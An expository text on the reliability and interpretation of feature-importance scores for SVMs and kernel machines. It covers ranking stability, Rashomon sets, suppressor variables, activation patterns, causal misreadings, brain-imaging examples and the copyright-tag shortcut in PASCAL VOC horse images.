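Suppose that two instruments measure the same quantity with small errors, and a sample has a positive case at (1.1, 0.9) and a negative case at (−1.1, −0.9). A linear SVM gives the instruments weights of 0.54 and 0.45. With an RBF kernel, γ = 0.5 and a hard margin, their elimination scores ΔJ are 0.19 and 0.07. Both methods therefore rank the first instrument higher. If the two instruments' errors were swapped, the cases would be (0.9, 1.1) and (−0.9, −1.1), and both rankings would be reversed.

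If the two instruments are equally good, swapping their columns turns any sample into another that is equally likely. The RBF kernel treats all features alike, so training on the swapped sample gives the same machine with the two features' roles exchanged. Each feature is therefore equally likely to rank above the other. Apart from ties, rankings from two independent samples will put this pair in opposite orders half the time, no matter how large the samples are. More data can settle the order only if one instrument is more useful than the other.

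### Measuring the stability of a list

To measure how much a selection method depends on the sample, analysts typically draw many bootstrap samples, run the method on each and compare the resulting lists. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 measures for this comparison and set out five properties that a good one should have:

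- It is defined for lists of any length, including lists of different lengths.
- It falls as the selection of individual features becomes more variable.
- It has upper and lower limits that do not depend on the number of features.
- It reaches its maximum only when all the lists are identical.
- It has the same expected value for all methods that select at random.

None of the 15 measures had all five properties, so the researchers proposed a new one. Let p be the share of M lists that include a certain feature. The sample variance of that feature's selection is s² = p(1 − p)M/(M − 1), which is zero if the feature is in every list or in none. With d features and an average list length of k,

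**stability = 1 − (average s² over all features) / [(k/d)(1 − k/d)].**

The denominator is the variance expected if the method picked k features at random. A stability of 1 means the lists are identical, and random selection gives 0 on average.

Take two top-ten lists that share four features. Twelve features appear in only one list, so each has p = 0.5 and s² = 0.5, and the variances add up to 6. If there are 100 features in all, the average variance is 0.06, the denominator is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the stability is 1 − 0.06/0.09 = 0.33. For two lists of equal length k with r features in common, the formula simplifies to

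stability = (r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d),

where k²/d is the overlap expected by chance. The same four shared features mean different things in data sets of different sizes:

| Features in the data set | Overlap expected by chance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | −0.20 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 7,129 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

With only 20 features, sharing four out of ten is worse than chance.

Nogueira and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for their measure, because a stability value computed from a limited number of lists is an estimate. They point out that researchers with many measures to choose from may be tempted to report the most flattering one.

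High stability does not make a list correct. A method that always selects the first ten columns has a stability of 1. A low score can also overstate how much two lists disagree, because the measure treats copies of a feature as unrelated. In example B, the lists {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₂} contain the same information, but their stability is −0.5.

### Cancer signatures that barely overlap

In the 2000s, several research groups published gene signatures, short lists of genes whose activity predicts how a patient's cancer will develop. *Identification of a robust gene signature that predicts breast cancer outcome* notes that the genes in such classifiers differed widely even for the same type of tumour. One explanation is that the studies had too few samples. Ein-Dor and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a robust list would require thousands.

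Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, tested the effect of sample size on real data by combining eight breast-cancer data sets into one of 1,372 samples. The overlap between independently developed signatures rose linearly with the number of samples but averaged only 16.6% at 600 samples. If the overlap grew in proportion to sample size, reaching 50% would take about 1,800 samples, a rough extrapolation that supports the estimate by Ein-Dor and colleagues.

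The predictions were much more stable than the gene lists. With 300 samples, different signatures agreed on up to 94.6% of predicted outcomes, although their genes overlapped even less than with 600 samples. *Analyses and interpretation of whole-genome gene expression from formalin-fixed paraffin-embedded tissue* reports a similar contrast. Only four of the 51 genes in one published list were among the 1,319 genes selected in the new analysis, yet those 51 genes correctly classified 39 of the study's 51 samples, or 76%. Another list shared almost half of its 21 genes with the new selection but was only slightly more accurate, at 80%.

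These results suggest a second explanation, which is that many different sets of genes predict about equally well, so there may be no single best short list. *Predictive gene lists for breast cancer prognosis* gives the same explanation. A larger sample can separate genes whose usefulness differs slightly, but it cannot rank interchangeable genes. Low overlap between gene lists is therefore weak evidence against a signature's predictions, but much stronger evidence against treating its list as the set of genes that matter.

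### The set of nearly equal models

Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given type that predict almost as well as a reference model. Fisher and colleagues define it as

R(ε) = {f : expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference model + ε},

where the analyst chooses ε.

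Example B has such a set even though its SVM solution is unique. The trained machine f_B has permutation scores of 0.5 for both x₁ and x₃. Another function with the same RBF kernel, f_A(x₁, x₂) · u(x₃)/u(1), gives the same outputs on every case that can occur, but its scores are 1.0 for x₁ and 0 for x₃. Swapping x₁ and x₃ in that function reverses the two scores. All three functions have zero hinge loss, and SVM training selects f_B only because its margin is wider, 0.92 against 0.65 for the other two. The equal scores of x₁ and x₃ therefore result from maximizing the margin, not from the data alone.

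Fisher and colleagues summarise a Rashomon set by its model class reliance, the lowest and highest importance a feature has across the models in the set. In example B, the range for x₁ spans at least 0 to 1.0. A wide range means that some good models rely on the feature much more than others do, while a low upper limit means that no good model relies on it heavily.

A separate range for each feature does not show the trade-off between x₁ and x₃, in which a machine that uses one less has to use the other more. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) therefore represents each model as a point whose coordinates are its importance scores for all features, so the whole set of models forms a cloud.

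Finding the range requires a search over all models in the set. Fisher and colleagues again use the ratio of the loss after shuffling to the loss before. They minimise a weighted sum of the two losses over the whole class of models. The minimum rules out certain combinations of losses and so limits the ratio, and a binary search over the weights tightens that limit. For kernel regression with squared error, each step is a quadratic problem with one quadratic constraint, which can be solved even when it is not convex. For the hinge loss of an SVM, the upper limit may be intractable, and the lower limit is tractable only under an extra condition.

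They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. Using data on 3,373 defendants in Florida, they trained RBF kernel regressions on 500 cases to predict the COMPAS score and measured importance on the other 2,873. The Rashomon set allowed about 10% more loss than the reference model. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling has no effect:

| Features shuffled together | Reference model | Range over the Rashomon set | 95% bootstrap interval |
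|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The two ranges do not overlap, so every model in the set ranks the second group above the first. The bootstrap intervals, which also account for variation between samples, overlap slightly. Applying the result to COMPAS itself requires assuming that some model in the set relies on these features, or on unmeasured stand-ins for them, as much as COMPAS does.

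A Rashomon set still depends on the sample, because new data produce a new set. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that existing importance measures for Rashomon sets are unstable when the data change slightly.

### A ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues prove a limit on what any single ranking can achieve when nearly equal models disagree. They define three properties:

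- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
- A ranking is **stable** if it is the same for all the models.
- A ranking is **complete** if it places one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

The theorem states that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if j scores higher than k in one model and lower in another. To prove this, suppose such a ranking exists. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features above the other, say j above k. Because it is stable, it also ranks j above k for the model in which k scores higher. But to be faithful to that model, it must rank k above j, which is a contradiction.

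The researchers checked the proof by computer and acknowledge that it is deliberately simple. The proof's assumption already contains most of the disagreement, so the result's practical importance depends on how often good models actually rank two features in opposite orders.

One study trained 20 models on each of 77 public data sets using XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, and changed only the random seed. It then compared the average absolute Shapley values within pairs of features whose correlation was above 0.5. In 52 data sets, or 68%, at least one such pair was unstable. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

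The 68% figure includes every data set with at least one unstable pair, even if both features in the pair are unimportant, and data sets with more features have more pairs that could qualify. It therefore does not show that most rankings are unreliable throughout. Correlation alone is not enough to make a pair unstable. In the breast-cancer data, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped at a rate of 48%. Mean area and mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and their flip rate was only 2%.

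### What carries over to support vector machines

The theorem holds for any type of model, but its assumption fails for an SVM when only the random seed changes. Caraker and colleagues list using a deterministic method that produces a single model as one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. An SVM with fixed data and settings is such a method, except in the rare cases where b is not uniquely determined. Boosted trees can also be deterministic. When Caraker and colleagues turned off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 of their models produced the same ranking.

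Exact copies also violate the assumption. An RBF machine treats a feature and its copy alike, as in example B, so any score that applies the same rule to both must give them equal values. In boosted trees, however, splitting on one copy makes the same split on the other redundant, so the choice between them can depend on the seed.

When the sample or the settings change, the assumption can also hold for SVMs. The two instruments above rank in opposite orders in machines trained on two different samples, so no complete ranking of them can be faithful to both machines. Changing C also reverses the order in the four-case example. Caraker and colleagues tested the effect of new samples on boosted trees by training 50 models with the same seed on different random selections of 80% of the breast-cancer cases. Of the 435 feature pairs, 45 were unstable in those models, compared with 67 when only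 XGBoost's internal sampling varied. An SVM would have no instability from internal sampling, but these experiments do not show how much it would have from changes in the training data.

Their quantitative results cover boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and the lasso (a linear model that sets many weights to zero), but not SVMs. The 68% from the survey and the 48% for perimeter and area both come from boosted trees with random sampling, so neither can be used to predict how often an SVM's ranking would change.

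The paper's formula for how unevenly two related features share importance also assumes boosting, in which the first feature chosen takes most of the shared signal and later trees fit what is left. If the features have a correlation of ρ, the formula gives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between their scores, or about 10 when ρ = 0.95. This is often too high even for boosted trees, whose measured ratios at that correlation were between 1.3 and 2.6. For an SVM, the formula gets the trend wrong. As two features become closer copies, the ratio in the formula grows without limit, while their scores in an RBF SVM approach equality. Near-copies can still swap ranks, but their scores show that the difference is small.

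### Averaging scores and reporting ties

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models, averages each feature's score over them and reports a tie when the averages are too close to separate. To test a pair of features, it divides the average difference between their scores by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the difference divided by √M for M models. A result between −1.96 and 1.96 counts as a tie.

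The researchers recommend at least 25 models, which brought the flip rate below 1% in one simulation with boosted trees. In another simulation, the rate fell from 16–19% to 3–4%. For perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data, the rate was still 30% with 25 models and reached zero only with 50, which may be an artefact because there were only 50 models to draw from. The number of models needed depends on the size of the difference in importance between two features relative to how much that difference varies between models, so 25 is not a general rule, even for trees.

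For an SVM, averaging over seeds achieves nothing because every seed produces the same trained model. The analyst has to resample the training cases instead and repeat the tuning on each resample. The test for ties also has to change, because its statistic grows with the number of resamples. Suppose the average difference between two features is 0.1 and its standard deviation across resamples is 0.5. With 25 resamples the test statistic is 1, a tie. With 400 it is 4, a clear difference, although the analyst has collected no new data. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the order is reversed in about 42% of resamples in either case. This percentage is more informative to report because it does not shrink as the number of resamples increases.

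An averaged ranking describes what a training method tends to produce, so an analyst who has to explain one machine in use should still compute feature importance for that machine.

Ties are also easier to interpret if the analyst scores the tied features as a group. In example B, the individual scores of x₁ and x₃ differ across the three functions that predict equally well, but shuffling the two features together gives a score of 1.0 for each function.

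## From importance to association and cause

A ranking can be the same for every sample, setting and model and still give a high place to a feature that has no association with the target. Suppose that one sensor records a signal z, which is 1 or −1, mixed with noise η, while a second sensor records only the noise:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η.

The target is z, and x₁ = z + x₂, where x₂ is noise independent of z. On its own, x₂ does not help predict z, and x₁ predicts it imperfectly. Using both features with weights (1, −1) recovers z exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = z. Here x₂ is a suppressor, a feature that is useful only because it cancels the noise in another feature.

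In a hypothetical medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A model must then use the patient's age to detect an unusual reading. Someone who sees age near the top of the importance ranking may wrongly conclude that older people get the disease more often.

### Which scores credit a suppressor

Wilming and colleagues worked out what various methods return for a general version of the two-sensor example, in which both features contain normally distributed noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier, scaled to a weight vector of length 1, has weights α and −αcs₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²). With squared error, the permutation scores are

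importance of x₁ = 2α + 2α²c²s₁²

importance of x₂ = 2α²c²s₁².

If x₁ contains any noise, the suppressor's score is zero only when c = 0, because x₂ then has nothing to cancel. In the two-sensor example, with the unscaled weights (1, −1) and noise of variance v, the score is 2 + 2v for x₁ and 2v for x₂. When v = 9, the scores are 20 and 18, so in noisy data the suppressor looks almost as important as the feature that carries the signal.

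Slopes, LIME, partial dependence plots (which show the average output as one feature varies) and both interventional and observational Shapley values also assign importance to x₂. Keeping only the top-ranked features can fail to remove this suppressor, because its weight is about twice that of x₁ when c = −0.8, s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15. FIRM and the activation pattern, which both account for how the features vary together in the data, were among the methods that gave x₂ exactly zero.

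An RBF machine behaves in the same way. If η is also 1 or −1, the training cases are (2, 1) and (0, −1) with a positive label and (0, 1) and (−2, −1) with a negative one. A linear hard-margin SVM learns exactly the weights (1, −1). With an RBF kernel, γ = 0.5 and a hard margin, the αᵢ are 1.15 for the first and last of these cases and 1.31 for the other two, and f equals the label on all four. The scores for this RBF machine are:

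| Score | x₁ | x₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel elimination score ΔJ | 2.44 | 1.14 |
| Permutation importance, hinge loss | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Loss of accuracy after dropping and retraining | 50 points | 25 points |
| Average absolute Shapley value, interventional | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| FIRM | 0.71 | 0 |
| Activation pattern (covariance with f) | 1.00 | 0 |

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested the problem on larger data sets. For each of several signal strengths, they generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The signal appeared only in the left half of the image. A strong noise pattern overlapped it in one corner and also covered a corner on the right. Linear classifiers separated the classes almost perfectly at the highest signal strength. The researchers then measured how often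 a pixel with signal outscored a pixel without it, where 50% is chance. Permutation importance and LIME levelled off at around 60%, while FIRM and the activation pattern came close to 100%.

The benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, so it favours methods that measure association. It shows how poorly the other methods measure association, but it does not show that they fail to describe the classifier.

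### The activation pattern

Stefan Haufe and others proposed the activation pattern in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings. A model's weights specify how to combine the features to recover a signal. The pattern reverses the direction and describes how strongly the recovered signal appears in each feature. To derive it, write each centred feature as a multiple of the model's output plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the output:

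xⱼ = aⱼ f(x) + εⱼ.

Taking the covariance of both sides with f removes the remainder and leaves Cov(xⱼ, f) = aⱼ Var(f), so

**aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f) / Var(f).**

Since Var(f) is the same for every feature, the covariances alone determine the ranking. For a linear model, Cov(xⱼ, f) = Σₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)wₖ, which is the jth entry of the features' covariance matrix times the weight vector. In the two-sensor example, x₁ has variance 1 + v, x₂ has variance v, and their covariance is v. With weights (1, −1), the pattern is (1 + v) − v = 1 for x₁ and v − v = 0 for x₂.

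Nothing in the definition requires f to be linear. For a kernel machine,

Cov(xⱼ, f) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ Cov(xⱼ, k(xᵢ, x)),

and in practice an analyst only has to predict every case once and compute one covariance per feature. That makes the pattern much cheaper than permutation importance or Shapley values, and it uses only inputs that occur in the data.

The suppressor's covariance with the output is zero only if the machine cancels the noise completely. With a linear kernel and C = 0.5, the SVM for the four training cases has weights (0.8, −0.6) instead of (1, −1). It still classifies every case correctly, but the covariance of x₂ with its output is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, compared with 1.0 for x₁. A suppressor in a heavily regularised machine can therefore have a small positive covariance with the output.

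A more serious limitation is that covariance detects only straight-line relationships. In example A, f_A = x₁x₂ at the four corners, so the covariance of x₁ with f_A is the average of x₁²x₂, which is zero. The pattern is zero for both features, although the machine needs both and neither is a suppressor. All three features in example B also score zero. The pattern can even miss a feature that predicts the target on its own, such as body weight when disease risk is high at both very low and very high weights.

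Conversely, the pattern assigns importance to features that a machine does not use if they are correlated with features that it does. An auditor therefore cannot use the pattern or FIRM to tell whether a machine uses a forbidden feature.

### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the activation pattern to single predictions of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

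1. Approximate the model near the case of interest by a linear one, using LIME, KernelSHAP or the gradient. Call its weights w.
2. Compute the linear model's output, w·x, for the training cases, and give more weight to those near the case of interest.
3. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with that output, divided by the output's weighted variance plus a constant that stabilises the estimate.

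Their worked example combines example A with a suppressor. Let s₁, s₂ and d be independent and normally distributed, and let

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d, with the label equal to the sign of s₁s₂.

The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂, so its sign is always the correct label. Its slopes in x₁, x₂ and x₃ are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. For a case with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, the slopes are 0.5, 2 and 1.5, so the suppressor x₃ ranks above x₁ by gradient.

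PatternLocal multiplies these weights by the features' covariances. If d has variance σ², x₃ has covariances of σ², −σ² and σ² with x₁, x₂ and itself, so its score is proportional to

σ²(w₁ − w₂ + w₃) = σ²(0.5 − 2 + 1.5) = 0.

The slopes always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0, so the suppressor gets a score of zero at every point, while x₁ and x₂ keep scores proportional to 0.5 and 2. The method also works at the corners of example A, where both features get equal, non-zero scores.

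This calculation uses the covariances of the whole population, which is correct only if the weighting in step 2 is very broad. With a narrow weighting, the nearby cases form a small round cloud in which the features are almost uncorrelated, and the scores return to the plain gradient. If σ² = 1 and the weights follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the scores at the same point are proportional to 0.38, 0.88 and 0.25, so the suppressor's score is more than a quarter of that of x₂. A narrower weighting therefore gives more local detail but less protection from suppressors.

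As in example A, no feature is associated with the label on its own, so a rule that requires such an association would reject all three. Feature x₃ differs from the other two because x₁ and x₂ together carry information about the label without it, while x₃ adds nothing to either of them alone.

To test PatternLocal, Gjølbye and colleagues used XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels with block shapes hidden in noise. The class depends on which shape is present, on whether two shapes have the same sign, or on the type of a randomly moved and rotated shape. In half of the settings, the noise is smoothed so that neighbouring pixels share it, which creates suppressors. The neural networks in the test were at least 90% accurate.

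PatternLocal located the shapes better than all the other methods in the sign task and in the moving-shape task with unsmoothed noise. In the moving-shape task with smoothed noise, it was no better than simple edge-detection filters, which do not examine the model. In the most direct test of suppression, the researchers kept the signal strength fixed in the sign task and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. PatternLocal's results remained stable while the other methods got worse.

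A second benchmark used 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions, which a network classified as round or irregular. The researchers measured how far they would have to move the importance scores on the image to match the true lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. Lower values are better. Integrated gradients, in the last row, adds up slopes along a path from a reference image to the actual one.

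| Method | All image regions | Only regions scored above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |

PatternLocal did best only when the researchers discarded all but the highest scores. Even then, 83% of its importance lay outside the lesions, compared with an average of 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied widely between images. The comparison may also favour PatternLocal because the researchers tuned each method's settings on images with known answers, which an analyst with real data would not have. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several methods had none. Neither benchmark included a kernel machine.

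### Should a suppressor count as important?

Someone who maintains the model has good reason to give a suppressor a high score. If the second sensor fails, predictions get worse. If a hospital stops recording age, its model can no longer adjust blood pressure for age. In the four-case example, dropping x₂ lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, and x₂ is strongly relevant in the sense of John and colleagues, because it changes the probability of the label once x₁ is known. A method that gave x₂ a score of zero would be misleading about which measurements to keep.

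In their benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence a model from features that are statistically related to the target. They argue that people who read an explanation usually assume that important features are related to the target, so only those features should count as important. Permutation importance, drop-and-retrain scores and Shapley values measure a feature's influence on the model. The activation pattern measures its relation to the target, but only as far as covariance can capture it. A researcher looking for features that differ between patients and healthy people needs this second kind of measure.

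Neither kind of score is enough for an auditor. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute because it predicts job performance, or because the weight removes the attribute's influence from another feature. Suppose an aptitude test gives men higher scores than equally able women. A model that subtracts this difference will rely heavily on sex, and removing sex would make its decisions less fair. The importance score for sex could be the same in a model that discriminates against women. To tell the two models apart, the auditor has to examine how the test scores depend on sex and whether the predictions also depend on it.

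Unlike x₂, real suppressors are also rarely perfectly uncorrelated with the target. Wilming and colleagues do not expect them to be, and they acknowledge that the correct score is unclear when they are correlated with it.

### Four ways to misread a score as an effect

A feature with a real association with the target may have no effect on it, and a feature with a low score may have a large effect. Causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, show how this happens. In the four small models below, all starting variables and noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, unless stated otherwise. The weights are those of the best predictor of the target, which a well-trained kernel machine would approximate. With squared error, a feature with zero weight also has a permutation score of zero.

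| Diagram | Feature | Weight in the best model | Change in the target if someone raises the feature by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder: dose ← severity → recovery, and dose → recovery | dose | 0 | 1 |
| Mediator: salt → blood pressure → stroke risk | salt | 0 | 1 |
| Collider: age → blood pressure ← disease | blood pressure | 1 | 0 |
| Collider: age → blood pressure ← disease | age | −1 | 0 |
| Proxy: blood marker ← infection → organ damage | marker | 1 | 0 |

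A **confounder** influences both a feature and the target. Suppose doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so that dose = severity + noise, while recovery = dose − 2 × severity + noise. If the data do not include severity, the drug's benefit and the disease's harm cancel exactly. Dose and recovery are then independent, and no method can find a relationship between them, although each extra unit of the drug raises recovery by 1. Confounding can also make a useless drug look beneficial or harmful.

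**Mediator.** A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. In the second model, blood pressure = salt + noise and stroke risk = blood pressure + noise. When blood pressure is among the features, salt adds no information, so it gets a weight of zero and dropping it does not raise the error. But eating more salt still raises the risk, so an analyst who concluded from the score that salt is harmless would be wrong.

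**Collider.** A collider is a common effect of two variables. In the third model, which is the two-sensor example with new names, blood pressure is the sum of an age effect and a disease effect. Blood pressure scores high because the disease raises it, but lowering it with a drug would not cure the disease. Age scores high only because it helps explain blood pressure, and age has no effect on the disease either.

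A proxy stands in for an unmeasured cause. In this example, marker = infection + noise and organ damage = 2 × infection + noise. A drug that lowers the marker without treating the infection would not change the damage, while reducing the infection by 1 would reduce the damage by 2. The marker's weight of 1 is therefore a wrong estimate of either effect. The heart rate in Watson's example of the symptom-free patient may be such a proxy.

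### One table, several kinds of effect

Adding the confounder, severity, to the model corrects the weight on dose. The best model is then recovery = dose − 2 × severity, and the weight of 1 on dose is the true effect of the drug. The weight of −2 on severity is its direct effect, which is the effect it would have if doctors did not adjust the dose. Doctors raise the dose by 1 when severity rises by 1, which offsets part of the loss, so the total effect of severity is −2 + 1 = −1.

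Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this mistake the "Table 2 fallacy" in 2013, after the table in which medical papers often list the adjusted results for all variables. Researchers choose the adjustments to isolate the effect of one exposure, so the other rows mix direct and total effects, and other confounders may distort them even when the main estimate is sound. Westreich and Greenland recommended stating which kind of effect each number represents and fitting a separate model for each total effect of interest.

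Readers can make the same mistake with every feature in an importance ranking. The ranking puts all the scores from one model on one scale, but no one chose the model's adjustments to estimate the effect of a main exposure. In the salt example, the analyst has to leave out blood pressure to estimate the total effect of salt, even though including it improves the predictions.

### Changing the input and changing the world

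Permutation importance and Shapley values replace a model's inputs. This is an intervention on the model, and the formula for f gives its exact result for an RBF machine. An intervention in the world changes a real quantity, which may alter other features, and its effect on the target may differ from its effect on the prediction.

The two-sensor example shows the difference between editing a record and changing the quantity it measures. Raising the recorded value of x₂ by 1 lowers the output x₁ − x₂ by 1, but if the noise itself rises by 1, both sensors record the increase and the output stays the same. In example B, changing the quantity has the larger effect because x₁ and its copy x₃ both record it. Editing x₁ alone at (1, 1, 1) takes f_B from 1 to 0, while changing the quantity from 1 to −1 changes both records and takes f_B to −1. Neither calculation shows what would happen to the target.

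This confusion is harmful when methods recommend changes to a person's data. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would alter a prediction. For the linear machine at the point (2, 1), the nearest point on the boundary is (1.5, 1.5), so the advice is to lower x₁ by 0.5 and raise x₂ by 0.5. Following it would change the prediction without affecting z. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant what to change. Following the advice may get the loan approved, but would not necessarily make the applicant more likely to repay. They cite a proof that finding the smallest effective action in general requires perfect knowledge of how the data arise, which observational data cannot provide.

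### How brain-imaging studies read the weights

Brain imaging has long faced these problems because neighbouring voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan, share noise. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, warn that a voxel with no information about a stimulus can get a large weight because it cancels noise in other voxels, and that an informative voxel can get a weight of zero if another carries the same information. They suggest interpreting a model's accuracy instead of its weights, for example with a searchlight, which trains a separate classifier on each small region of the brain.

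Papers from 2026 differ in whether they transform the weights before interpreting them. In *Optimal location for gesture decoding in the sensorimotor cortex*, Kromm, Branco and colleagues (2026) used raw weights. They trained linear SVMs to distinguish 20 hand gestures that ten people made in a scanner. They then averaged the absolute weights over the 190 pairs of gestures and took the high values in the hand region as a sign that it contained the most informative features. The weights alone don't show this, because some of the high values could come from noise-cancelling voxels.

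However, the study also ran a searchlight, which does not depend on weights. Accuracy was highest in the same region, at 19–32%, compared with 5% for guessing. The conclusion about the hand region is therefore well supported, but mainly by the searchlight. This distinction matters because the study aimed to decide where to implant electrodes. A voxel that cancels noise from the scanner or from head movement may not help an electrode that does not record that noise.

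In *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, Giubergia, Mascheretti and colleagues (2026) trained linear SVMs to identify which of 77 young people had dyslexia from the strength of connections between brain regions, with accuracies of 65–78%. They explained that SVM weights have no direct neurophysiological meaning, so they multiplied the weights by the features' covariance matrix to get the activation pattern. Before training, they had kept only connections that individually differed between the two groups, so few pure suppressors could have reached the SVM.

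The paper then describes the transformed weights as the contribution of dyslexia to each connection and identifies the brain areas that dyslexia affects most. The transformation does not justify this causal reading. The same covariances would arise if the connections contributed to dyslexia, if a third factor influenced both, or if children with dyslexia read less and their brains developed differently as a result. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, a measure of intelligence and inattention, which removes some alternative explanations but not these.

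Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, used kernel ridge regression to predict from brain connectivity whether participants identified as African American or white American. Accuracy was 85.3% in one data set and 81.7% in another. The transformed weights, averaged by brain region, correlated at 0.73 between the two data sets. These results are good evidence of a reproducible association, but they do not establish its cause.

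The paper also reports that education and substance use mediate the association between ethnicity or race and connectivity. This result is causal only if group membership affects these factors, the factors affect connectivity, and no unmeasured variable affects both the factors and connectivity. Childhood conditions, however, could easily influence both education and brain development. The prediction model also adjusted for education and income. If education is a mediator, this adjustment removed part of the difference that the study was meant to explain, and the weights reflect only what was left.

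### What a causal claim requires

The most direct way to establish an effect is to change the feature and observe the target. If researchers assign doses at random in the confounder example, severity no longer influences the dose, and patients who receive one more unit recover by 1 more on average. A model trained on the experimental data would give dose a weight of 1 even if severity was not recorded. Kriegeskorte and Douglas similarly recommend controlling brain activity experimentally to test whether it affects later processing or behaviour.

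Where an experiment is impossible, an analyst can assume a causal diagram and show that, if it is correct, the available data determine the effect. This second step is called identification. If severity is the only common cause of dose and recovery, the effect follows from the adjustment formula

**expected recovery if everyone received dose t = average over severity s of E[recovery | dose = t, severity = s].**

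The average uses the severity of all patients, not just those who received dose t. A kernel machine can estimate the expectation inside the formula. In the example, the result is t minus twice the average severity, so it rises by 1 for each unit of the drug, which is the correct effect.

A partial dependence plot for dose uses this same calculation, so it can have a causal meaning, but only if the model's other features account for all confounding and include no variables that the dose affects, such as mediators. The data must also contain patients at each dose for every level of severity. Otherwise, an RBF machine fills the gaps with values that move towards b, and the average includes them.

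Data alone do not determine the causal diagram. If x and y are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the data have the same distribution whether x raises y by 0.5 per unit or y raises x by 0.5 per unit. An importance score computed from those data is therefore the same in both cases, even though setting x to a new value changes y only in the first.

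## What importance rankings have revealed

Importance scores have led researchers to facts that they could then confirm by other means, including a flaw in a widely used collection of photographs and signals in DNA that biologists already knew from separate work. The scores cannot establish causation.

### A photographer's tag on pictures of horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare programs for recognising 20 classes of object, such as boats, sheep and horses. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) examined two classifiers trained on such photographs, a neural network and a linear SVM that worked on Fisher vectors. A Fisher vector summarises an image by comparing many small patches of it with 256 typical patterns and recording how the patches differ from them on average. Doing this for the whole image and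 for seven parts of it gives about 330,000 numbers per image.

Bach and colleagues show that this SVM is equivalent to a kernel machine on the unnormalised Fisher vectors. It has a weight for each of the 330,000 numbers but none for any part of the picture that a person could point to. To score the pixels, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the calculation:

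1. Divide the SVM's output among the Fisher coordinates. Each coordinate receives its weight times its value, plus an equal share of b.
2. Divide each coordinate's score among the patches, in proportion to what each patch contributed to that coordinate.
3. Spread each patch's score evenly over the pixels that the patch covers.

In principle, the pixel scores add up to f(x). But the second step is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two patches contribute 3 and −2.9 to a coordinate with a score of 1, they receive scores of 30 and −29. The researchers therefore enlarged the denominator by a constant. This gave better heatmaps, but the scores no longer add up exactly.

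The SVM nearly matched the network on horses, with an average precision of 80.45% against 81.60%, but trailed it by 24 points on sheep. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks the pictures of a class above all others. In the heatmaps for horses, the network's scores lay on the horse and rider, while the SVM's were concentrated in the bottom left corner, where a copyright tag appeared. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which was distinctive of that class. Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test pictures had the tags too.

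In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, a follow-up by largely the same group, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the SVM no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the SVM classified it as a horse. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its master.

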